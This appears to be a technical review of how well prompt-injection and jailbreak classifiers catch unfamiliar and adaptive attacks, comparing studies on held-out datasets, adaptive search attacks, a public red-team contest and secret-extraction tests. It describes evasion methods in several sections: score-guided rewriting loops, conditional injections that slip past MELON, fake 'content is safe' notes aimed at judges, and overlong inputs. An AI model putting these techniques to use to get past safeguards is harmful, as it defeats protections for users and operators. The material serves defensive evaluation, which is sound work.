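Developers train classifiers on known attacks, but the email assistant will also receive new ones. A classifier that catches only known attacks gives little protection against someone who writes a new one. Published accuracy figures are often a poor guide to how well a classifier catches new attacks, because the test texts usually come from the same collections as the training texts.

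### Why the usual test flatters a classifier

To test a classifier, developers usually pool several public collections, set aside perhaps a fifth of the texts at random, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on that fifth. The classifier has therefore been trained on thousands of texts from the same sources as the test texts, in the same format and often by the same writers.

A classifier could score perfectly on two of the collections in Fomin's study by recognising features that all the texts in each collection share. LLMail consists entirely of injections from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant, and every text has the same layout, with one label before the subject and another before the body. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, each preceded by the same developer instructions containing the same password. A classifier that relied on the layout and the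 password might miss the same attacks in another format.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of models trained to resist attacks, describes two shortcuts besides trigger words such as "ignore". One is position, since indirect injections tend to come at the end of the input. The other is topic, since security tasks, such as authenticating a user, appear mostly in attack examples.

According to *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), popular public attack datasets rely on outdated, repetitive templates that many defences have already been trained on, so a detector that only spots keywords can still score well.

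An early version of the detector in *GuardNet* (2026) did well on its own data but had an F1 score of only 0.46 on a dataset it had not trained on. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are attacks, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Leaving out one collection at a time

Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, measured the size of this effect using 18 datasets. They contain 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, and cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin merged the smallest dataset with a near-identical one, then held out each dataset in turn, trained a probe on the rest and tested it on the one held out.

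The main measure was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5.

The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The share of pairs in which a harmless text outscored an attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Part of the drop in AUC may come from pooling the scores of 17 separate probes, whose scales can differ.

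The probes' AUC fell by 8.0 points on Google's Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 points on Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 points on Qwen-3.5-2B. All of these probes had scored above 0.99 with random splits, so the usual test did not reveal that the Qwen probes would lose about twice as much as the Gemma probe.

Accuracy also fell on individual datasets. Six of them have official test sets, which allow a comparison between a probe trained on the same source and one that was not. The two columns use somewhat different samples of each dataset.

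| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and instruction hijacking, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Harmless company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | Overrides and political bias, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
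| SafeGuard | Context manipulation, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron result is the most worrying for the email assistant. Since all of these emails are harmless, 82.6% accuracy means the probe flagged 17.4% of them, compared with 0.8% when Enron was in the training data. Most of the other emails in training contained attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat the email format itself as a sign of an attack.

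Results on unfamiliar attacks were also hard to predict. InjecAgent is a set of 1,054 simulated tool responses with injected instructions, which the probes had not been trained on. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because probes on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught fewer attacks than the one on Llama-3.1-8B: 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at the final layer.

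Fomin also tried leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on the indirect-injection datasets was 62.3% when the probe had trained on the other datasets in that category and 61.6% when it had trained on none of them. Overall, examples of indirect injection from one source hardly helped the probe recognise those from another.

### Measuring the shortcuts

To examine what the classifiers relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable pattern. A classifier trained on the features assigns a weight to each, and Fomin measured how well that weight survives the removal of a dataset:

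r_j = the minimum over all datasets i of w_j(without i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the collections, and r_j is the feature's retention. Suppose a feature's weight is 2.0 with all the collections, 1.9 without A, 2.1 without B and 0.2 without C. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.1, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.1. Nearly all of the feature's value as a sign of attack came from collection C. If the lowest weight had been 1.7, the retention would have been 0.85, and the feature would be more likely to be a real sign of attack. A negative retention means that leaving out a collection changed the feature from a sign of attack to a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse.

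Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most influential features on Llama, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the share would have been 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. But the measure can find shortcuts that a simpler check would miss. One feature was much more active on attacks than on harmless texts, yet it kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

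Deleting all 14 of these shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features could substitute for them. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance.

In a more direct test, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the model's activations that best identified which dataset a text came from. The probe's overall result on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The probe should have improved if the removed directions had carried only information about the source, so the signals that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack. This makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

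This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. The others were training against an opponent that predicts the dataset, two ways of reweighting datasets by size, reweighting by attack category, balancing attacks against harmless texts, and deleting the shortcut features on Gemma. Deleting the features helped most, gaining 0.7 points compared with the 8 points lost. Fomin didn't test every setting, so a better-tuned version might do more.

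### Released products on the same texts

Fomin ran several released detectors on the same collection. Llama Guard, also from Meta, is a classifier for harmful content in conversations.

| Detector | Indirect injections caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | 27.4% | 28.9% | 3.0% |
| Protect AI's detector | 8.0% | 73.6% | 4.2% |
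| deepset's detector | over 99.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe, tested on held-out datasets | 66.7% | 71.2% | 6.8% |

The detector from deepset, which also made one of the datasets, flagged 99.8% of harmful requests, but it flagged most harmless text too and would block most of the email assistant's mail. Protect AI's detector did well on jailbreaks but missed more than 90% of indirect injections. Prompt Guard 2 raised very few false alarms and caught over a third of the indirect injections, so it might be worth running as one layer, but not as the main defence.

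The comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage. The probe was trained on the benchmark's other datasets, while Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to look only for explicit overrides. Some of the attacks may also have been harmless. More than half of the indirect injections came from BIPIA, a dataset that inserts instructions into emails, tables and code. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that many of these instructions are ordinary requests, such as to recommend a book, which a detector arguably shouldn't flag. If Fomin's sample included them, the products' true detection rates are higher than the table suggests.

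A language model acting as judge was no more predictable. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four differently worded instructions and tested each on indirect injections and harmless texts. Asked a plain question, the model caught 11% of the attacks and flagged 1.4% of the harmless texts. Adding three examples raised these figures to 46% and 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, and it also flagged 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A larger model might depend less on the wording. In PromptArmor's tests, GPT-4.1 made almost no errors as a judge, but the tests used only four well-known attack templates.

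Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also trained detectors on some public collections and tested them on others. The best detector changed from one test to the next. Encoders did best overall, but a simple model that counts words and word pairs was competitive on a test whose harmless texts contained suspicious words. A developer therefore can't safely choose a classifier by its rank on someone else's data.

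### Prompts written for the test

Even if Fomin's probe wasn't trained on a public dataset, a commercial product may have been. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, reduced this risk by adding 145 newly written prompts to 1,300 from public sources. The study tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers designed to detect harmful requests rather than prompt injection.

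Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The ranking on public prompts poorly predicted the ranking on new ones.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's makers may have trained it on the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder because they often use a professional pretext, whereas many of the public ones openly ask for something harmful. In one new prompt, a person claiming to work for a supplier asks how to access the supplier database. Some readers would call that request harmless, and a classifier can't check the claim. The accuracy figures also have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points because they come from only 145 prompts.

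Even so, a 57-point drop is too large for sampling error to explain. It suggests that the guardrail that scored best on familiar requests relied heavily on how openly harmful they were. An injected email written as an office note would exploit the same weakness, though Young didn't test one.

Detectors can do much better when new attacks resemble those in their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make an application reveal its developer's instructions. In tests that left each of four families of such attacks out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the omitted attacks, with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, and the harmless test prompts came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts.

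*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a more demanding test of DeFuse, a detector for injections that take effect only when a trigger condition is met. The researchers used different attack components, such as triggers and payloads, for training and testing, and placed the attacks inside other text. DeFuse caught 88.0% of the new attacks and flagged 4.7% of harmless emails from Enron. On attacks without surrounding text, its AUC was 0.9999, but the paper warns that the detector may have relied on a shortcut to get a score so close to perfect.

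These results are encouraging for a developer who knows which attack to expect. They also fit Fomin's finding, because new combinations of known parts are much closer to the training data than a collection somebody else put together.

### Missed attacks with near-zero scores

A missed attack would do less damage if its score were close to the threshold, because the application could send uncertain cases to a person or a slower check. Biswas tested whether this would work for Protect AI's detector and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in the deepset collection, then kept it fixed for every other test, as Shire and Kim did with their detectors.

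The indirect attacks came from BIPIA, without the ordinary requests. Some inserted scams or misinformation into a document. Others, which Biswas calls hijacks, were instructions to change the model's output, for example by translating it or replacing words with emoji.

| Attacks | Protect AI missed | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) missed | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
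| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacks in documents | 69% | 69% | 97% |

The detectors were good at catching jailbreaks, which resemble their training data, but poor at catching hijacks. Biswas measured how wrong the detectors were about the attacks they missed by averaging 1 − p over those attacks, where p is the detector's score. A value near 1 means the detector scored the missed attacks as almost certainly harmless. The value was at least 0.99 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

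This result is partly due to the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028, because any attack that falls below such a threshold must have a very low score. Biswas acknowledges this, but adds that the missed attacks scored only about 0.001 to 0.007 on average. Sending borderline emails to a person would therefore catch few of these attacks, because most are not borderline.

Choosing a better threshold didn't help either. Biswas reset each detector's threshold using the harmless documents from the indirect tests, again allowing 1% false alarms, and the detectors then missed 96% to 100% of the hijacks. Protect AI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on this test, so a harmless document was more likely than not to score higher than an attack.

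A further experiment suggests why. Protect AI's detector gave harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own, but 0.07 when they were inside a document. When Biswas surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of text, the score was 0.007 with normal prose and 0.60 with meaningless padding, so the ordinary text hid the attack, not the extra length. Prompt Guard 2 scored these instructions near zero in every setting. Neither detector scored the instructions higher for being inside a document, even though this is what makes an injection indirect.

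Many of the missed attacks also worked. Biswas ran the indirect injections against two small Qwen models with no other defence, and about 41–43% succeeded. Attacks the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught. The larger Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector each missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked.

The indirect tests used only 210 attacks from one source, and half of the inputs were no longer than 19 tokens, much shorter than most emails. The rates could be quite different in a real inbox. But three detectors from two companies had the same weakness, and Fomin's larger sample is consistent with this.

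A detector can sometimes distinguish a new attack from harmless text but still miss it because its threshold is too high. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier for harmful requests on 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that splits up a request and hides it in a harmless template. The classifier caught none of them at its default threshold of 0.25, but at 0.03 it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts.

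The false-alarm figure is less reassuring because all the harmless prompts in training and testing came from one collection, AlpacaEval. The classifier may just have learned to recognise AlpacaEval prompts. The developer also has to see a new attack before knowing where to move the threshold.

Biswas found a similar threshold problem with a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B. The judge had an AUC of 0.91 on the hijacks, far better than the encoders, but missed 80.5% of them at the threshold set on direct prompts. A developer could catch some of the missed hijacks by adjusting the threshold.

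The judge was also partly swayed by instructions in the text it was meant to assess. Biswas added a note to about 210 malicious texts, telling the classifier that the content was safe and how to answer. The judge then missed 31 attacks that it had caught before and caught 10 that it had missed. The same note made the encoders flag more of the texts. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 56% of them without the note and 4% with it, probably because the note's commands resemble known attacks. An attacker who tried to influence the judge this way would therefore risk being detected by an encoder, which is a reasonable argument for using both.

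### Does retraining close the gap?

Defenders of classifiers can reply that providers can update them after release. If a provider keeps adding new attacks to the training data, most of the attacks a classifier receives should soon resemble ones it was trained on.

The best evidence comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), in which Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

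Retraining every week prevented most of this decline. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Each week's detector labelled the new texts for training the next one, so retraining required no new human labels. This worked as well as using the correct labels, because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the old detector to recognise most of the new ones.

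The data made that slow change likely. Piet and colleagues created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling 76 templates from a public website by popularity and combining them with different harmful requests. A retrained detector would therefore have been tested on many templates that were already in its training data. They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

When Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two automated attack methods absent from its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. A detector that misses a new attack also labels it harmless for the next round of training, so without outside help, retraining could reinforce the mistake.

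Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for new jailbreaks by their effects. If a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the rest of the prompt makes the model answer those too. It caught 51% of one unfamiliar attack's attempts and 79% of the other's. The method would be harder to use for the email assistant, because sending a document to the wrong person produces no obviously harmful text.

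Researchers have studied this problem for longer in malware detection, where detectors also miss more attacks of kinds absent from their training data. In a 14-month test reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), malware from families absent from the original training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples. Without retraining, the detector caught 70–96% of this malware, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families. In the last two months, overall detection was 99.5% with monthly retraining and 96.2% without it.

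Retraining can also be quick. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) needed a median of two update steps to adapt to a new wave of jailbreaks, without getting worse on familiar prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to update its guardrail against jailbreaks and harmful content. The system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In its first two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person having to take over.

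An update can begin only after a person or system notices the attack. Ming and colleagues point out that AdaptiveGuard retrains when an input looks unusual, so harmful text that resembles ordinary traffic may never trigger an update. Sangfor's staff look for new jailbreaks in customer reports, research papers and security forums, and a separate check groups unusual conversations by topic. Either way, the system needs at least 30 examples before it generates training data.

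Updating a classifier with examples of a new attack suits attacks that spread from one user to another, as popular jailbreaks do. It would also suit the reused templates that Forcepoint found on several websites. The first recipients are exposed until the update arrives, but later ones benefit. If an attacker writes a single email to steal one company's salary files, the provider may never see 30 examples to train on.

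## Do classifiers hold against attackers who adapt to them?

An attacker who wants a company's salary files can run a draft email through a copy of the classifier and reword it until it passes. Tests with fixed attacks don't measure how well a classifier resists this. When researchers let attackers revise their injections, every classifier they tested missed some. The attackers' success rates ranged from under 5% to over 90%, partly because researchers gave them very different amounts of information.

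### How an adaptive attack works

Most adaptive attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. The attacker, or a language model working for them, proposes several versions of the email.
2. They run each version against the defended assistant and score how close it came to working.
3. They select the versions that came closest.
4. They revise these, using what the scores revealed, and go back to step 2.

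The email has to score below the classifier's threshold and still get the assistant to act. A blunt order might score 0.99 and never reach the model, while a vague hint might score 0.01 but have no effect. The loop searches for a text in between, perhaps one that scores 0.3 and still gets the files sent. A classifier withstands the attack only if no such text exists, or if finding one takes more effort than the attacker will put in.

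Detailed feedback speeds up the search for an attack that works. If a new version lowers the classifier's score from 0.99 to 0.80, an attacker who can see the score knows the change helped, even though the classifier blocks both versions. An attacker who sees only whether the files arrive can't tell the two failures apart.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. If a defence depends on a secret design, it fails for all its users once the design leaks, and they may not know about the leak. The assumption is true for many classifiers, because anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or Protect AI's detector and see the score it gives any text.

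*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites image recognition as a precedent, where many defences against doctored images withstood fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020, researchers broke thirteen such defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests. A developer's own adaptive test is therefore better than a test with fixed attacks, but it may still be too weak.

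### Four classifiers against a well-equipped attacker

The most thorough test so far is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025; USENIX Security 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

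Four of the 12 defences were classifiers: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues tested each one in an agent on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attack texts, eight at a time, after reading a selection of earlier attempts and their results. A second language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would have given the search little guidance. The attacker also received the classifier's verdict and confidence score, and had up to 800 attempts at each case.

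The table gives attack success rates for agents built on three different models. The static attack is AgentDojo's important-message template.

| Classifier | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% |
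| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% |

Prompt Guard barely reduced this attacker's success rate. PIGuard did best, stopping roughly 30–40% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the Gemini agent behind it completed only 39% of harmless tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Protect AI's detector reduced harmless task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks. Its 81% attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher than the rate with no defence because it is based on fewer attack tasks. Nasr and colleagues left out the tasks where the detector misclassified the secret the attacker wanted as an attack and deleted it.

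A static test can make a vulnerable agent look secure. The static attack never succeeded against the GPT-5 Mini agent, with or without a classifier, but the adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of cases when the agent had no defence.

The classifiers made the attacker work harder. Against the Gemini agent, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no defence, 21 with Prompt Guard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. Even 46 attempts is very little for an automated attacker, though these figures somewhat understate the extra work because they exclude failed searches.

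Many of the successful texts resembled the polite office note. One told the agent that company policy required a small administrative step whenever somebody rescheduled a meeting, and that step was the action the attacker wanted. The search also generated texts that used encodings, foreign languages, computer code and fake system logs, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. They argue that a detector couldn't catch such texts without flagging many more harmless ones. They still consider detectors worth using against unsophisticated attackers, as a "useful—but limited" part of a wider defence.

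### A contest with 500 people

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo. The 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences, including Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector. Participants typed an injection into a web form, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Together they beat every challenge, although they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

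The automated search had attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence, and succeeded in 69% of them. For each of the 29, at least one person succeeded. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each combination and the search ran only once. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

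With Prompt Guard 2 in place, between 1% and 24% of contest submissions succeeded, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the rate was higher than without the classifier. A classifier is unlikely to help attackers, so the people who faced it were probably more skilled or had already practised. The contest is good evidence that skilled people can get past these classifiers, but we can't tell from it how many attacks a classifier prevents.

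### Detectors that rely on a secret

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack DataSentinel, which flags any text that stops its own model from repeating a secret string. An attacking model proposed texts and was rewarded when DataSentinel's model repeated the string and the target model switched to the attacker's task. Training made texts like the rewarded ones more likely. Early attempts failed almost completely, but the attacking model then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them.

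The test used two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and detecting spam. The attacker got the target model to do one when the developer had asked for the other, with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The successful text redefined spam detection to include judging sentiment as a step, rather than telling the model to abandon its task.

MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request and looks for matching tool calls. Against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of MELON and in 95% with access to its paper and code. The informed attacker soon began writing conditional injections, which ask for the harmful action only if the model is working on the user's real task, so the second run produces no matching call. These results suggest that keeping MELON's design secret would have protected its users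 only a little.

### Why other studies report lower rates

Several other groups have tested classifiers against adaptive attackers who had fewer attempts or less information. *AutoDojo* is a benchmark that rewrites injections for each defence it tests. Its attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses, gets six rounds of revision, and learns only how often each text worked. Russinovich used the same method in the CounterSteer paper, and the AttriGuard team adapted the search that Nasr and colleagues used. All three tested PIGuard, so their results are easiest to compare on that classifier.

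| Study | Agent's model | What the attacker learns | Attempts | Success against PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Classifier's score and verdict, agent's output | Up to 800 | 71% |
| He and colleagues (AttriGuard) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defence's design and decisions, agent's output | Up to 200 | 52% |
| Russinovich | Qwen3-30B | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 36% |
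| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 28% |
| Russinovich | gpt-oss-20b | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 17% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number of successes | 6 rounds | 5% |

He et al. and Ma et al. both tested PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and He et al.'s attacker succeeded about ten times as often. The number of attempts explains less of this difference than one might expect. Half of the 32 successes by He et al.'s attacker took four attempts or fewer, so it beat about a quarter of the 61 cases in fewer attempts than Ma et al.'s attacker had rounds. Raising the limit for He et al.'s attacker from 200 attempts to 500 increased its success rate only from 52% to 57%.

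What the attacker knows probably matters more. In the study by He and colleagues, the attacker knew the user's request as well as the defence's design and decisions, and could write a text for that request alone. Ma and colleagues required one text to work for all the requests that might lead an agent to read it, which is much harder. They also counted only newly written texts, not the known attacks the search started from.

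Russinovich did count the starting texts, and they account for most of the successes. With gpt-oss-20b, attacks succeeded in 67% of cases with no defense and 53% behind Prompt Guard 2, where the starting texts alone reached 50%. For PIGuard with Qwen3-30B, the starting texts reached 33%, and six rounds of revision added only three points. These results therefore reflect unfamiliar attacks more than adaptation. They still show a weakness in Prompt Guard 2, because an attacker could do nearly as well by copying published texts as by revising them.

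The studies disagree most about Protect AI's detector. Nasr and colleagues beat it in 90% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six-round attacks succeeded only about 15% of the time, both in Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini and in Russinovich's on gpt-oss-20b. The detector flags so much text that few attacks get past it unless the attacker can see its score and revise the text to lower it. In Russinovich's tests, this flagging also cut the number of harmless tasks the agent completed to 47% of normal. PIGuard cut it to 58%, and Prompt Guard 2 had no effect. Russinovich was comparing these filters with his own defence, but the pattern matches what the other groups found.

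The result also depends on how much the user leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much of the action depends on outside content. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks got past PIGuard in 17% of cases when the user specified everything, but in 54% when the user asked the agent to do whatever a document or web page required. In the second situation, an attacker only needs to add an ordinary-looking item to a to-do list. The request about Dana's document falls between the two, because the user names the action but leaves the choice of document to the email.

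Filters built on larger language models also did worse in tests by other researchers than in their developers' tests. In tests by He and colleagues, an attacker beat PromptArmor in 30% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 41% with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.34% in its developers' test. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a model to delete injected passages, which reduced average attack success from over 40% to about 2%. They left out optimisation-based attacks, which they considered hard to mount against commercial models. When Ma and colleagues tested DataFilter with GPT-4o-mini, the static attack succeeded in 13% of cases and the adaptive one in 33%.

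An attacker with access to the model's internals can use gradients, which show how each small change to the text would affect the output. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) used gradients to fool an agent and a detector built on a language model at the same time. In 16 AgentDojo cases, the number of successful attacks rose from zero to five. But access to the internals doesn't always make an attack stronger. Gradient methods work poorly on long inputs, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that change the wording directly.

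### Which attacker is realistic?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether any attacker, not just a typical criminal, could break these defences. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a day on rented hardware is enough to beat it. An attacker who sees the user's request and the defence's decisions is unlikely in practice, according to He and colleagues, who use one only as a stress test. Ma and colleagues defend their weaker attacker as the realistic one, because somebody who plants text that redirects payments can count the payments that arrive but never learns about the attempts that failed.

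How well a classifier protects the email assistant against an adaptive attacker depends on what the attacker can test attacks on. If the developer uses a free classifier, the attacker can download it and see every score without sending the victim anything. If the assistant is a commercial product, the attacker can open an account, send test emails to their own inbox, and see what the assistant does, though probably not the classifier's score. The attacker would learn least from a company's private assistant that uses a hosted classifier.

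An attacker who tests an injection beforehand still can't copy the victim's inbox or know what the victim will ask, so the text often fails when it reaches the victim. Russinovich took 2,018 texts that had hijacked an email assistant in the public contest and replayed them against an undefended gpt-oss-20b. They worked in 128 of 2,052 attempts, or 6%. At that rate, an attacker who emailed 50 employees could still expect about three successes if nothing else stopped the attack.

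Developers who use a downloadable classifier and might attract a determined attacker should therefore plan for results close to those of Nasr and colleagues. The six-round results are a better guide to an attacker who makes a few attempts without a copy of the system. The percentages will change, because these agents ran on older models and the newest ones follow far fewer injections. But attackers can also use newer models, and Ma and colleagues expect their method to improve as the model that writes the attacks improves.

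### Nine defences over 500 rounds

An output filter can look for the specific information that must not get out, instead of trying to recognise an attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product.

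The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a set of developer instructions containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to extract them, so this was direct injection. It sent ten attacks per round, carried the five best into the next round, and drew on more than 40 strategies. Software scored each response from 0 to 1, giving 0.3 for each secret revealed and smaller amounts for the assistant's name and for any run of seven or more words copied from the instructions.

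Deep and colleagues tested nine configurations: no defence, six single defences and two combinations. The undefended model revealed everything within 25 rounds. They ran each of the other eight until a response scored at least 0.9 or 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Round in which a response first scored 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language-model classifier on the input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
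| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these combined | Never |
| All except the output filter | Never (highest score 0.1) |

The input classifier failed first. Deep and colleagues give only one breaking point per defence, so the gap between rounds 39 and 49 may be due to chance. Their classifier was also a prompted copy of Gemini rather than a trained encoder like PIGuard. Still, fewer than 400 attempts defeated the classifier and the text patterns together.

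A short test would have missed most of these failures. In the first 25 rounds, no response from the model with security rules before and after its instructions scored above 0.05. The attacks usually made almost no progress for many rounds, and then the score jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A developer can't infer from a long run of failed attacks that the next one will fail too.

Layers that each failed alone did much better together, at least against this attacker. In the last row of the table, the combination without an output filter never revealed a secret in 5,000 attacks. Only 23 attacks produced any leak, and none scored more than 0.1, less than the score for a single secret. Deep and colleagues give this result too little attention when they conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke.

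The output filter is ordinary code that compares each response with the developer's instructions and blocks it if they share a string of text. The filter doesn't interpret the text, so instructions written by an attacker can't change how it works. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to each of the two configurations that included the filter.

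The filter's perfect record is partly a result of how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring software looked for exact strings from the instructions, so the filter would have blocked nearly anything the software counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had paraphrased, encoded or spelled out letter by letter. They also saw attackers learn about a secret from changes in how the model refused, without the model stating it. The result is strong evidence that the filter stops verbatim copies, but not that the secrets were safe.

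The filter's list was also unusually easy to check, because the developer knew all three secrets in advance and no user had a good reason to receive them. The email assistant could use the same kind of rule for a password or an access token. That rule would help much less with the salary files, which the assistant might summarise in new words, or with the budget document, which the user wants to send. The budget document contains the same text whether it goes to Dana or to an attacker, so a fixed rule would have to check the recipient.

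## Can a filter in front of the model see enough to decide?

Filters at the request boundary often lack the information needed to recognise an attack. They may receive only part of the model's input, and may have no record of who wrote a sentence or what the user asked for. They also usually have far less time to compute than the model. Better training data may not remove these limits.

### What the filter receives

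OpenAI's GPT-5.1 accepts about 400,000 tokens, but Prompt Guard 2 accepts only 512, so a developer would have to cut a full input into nearly 800 segments to screen it. The classifier scores each segment separately, and combining the scores can't recover a meaning that depends on several segments. Attackers can exploit this gap with overlong inputs, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Prompt Overflow*.

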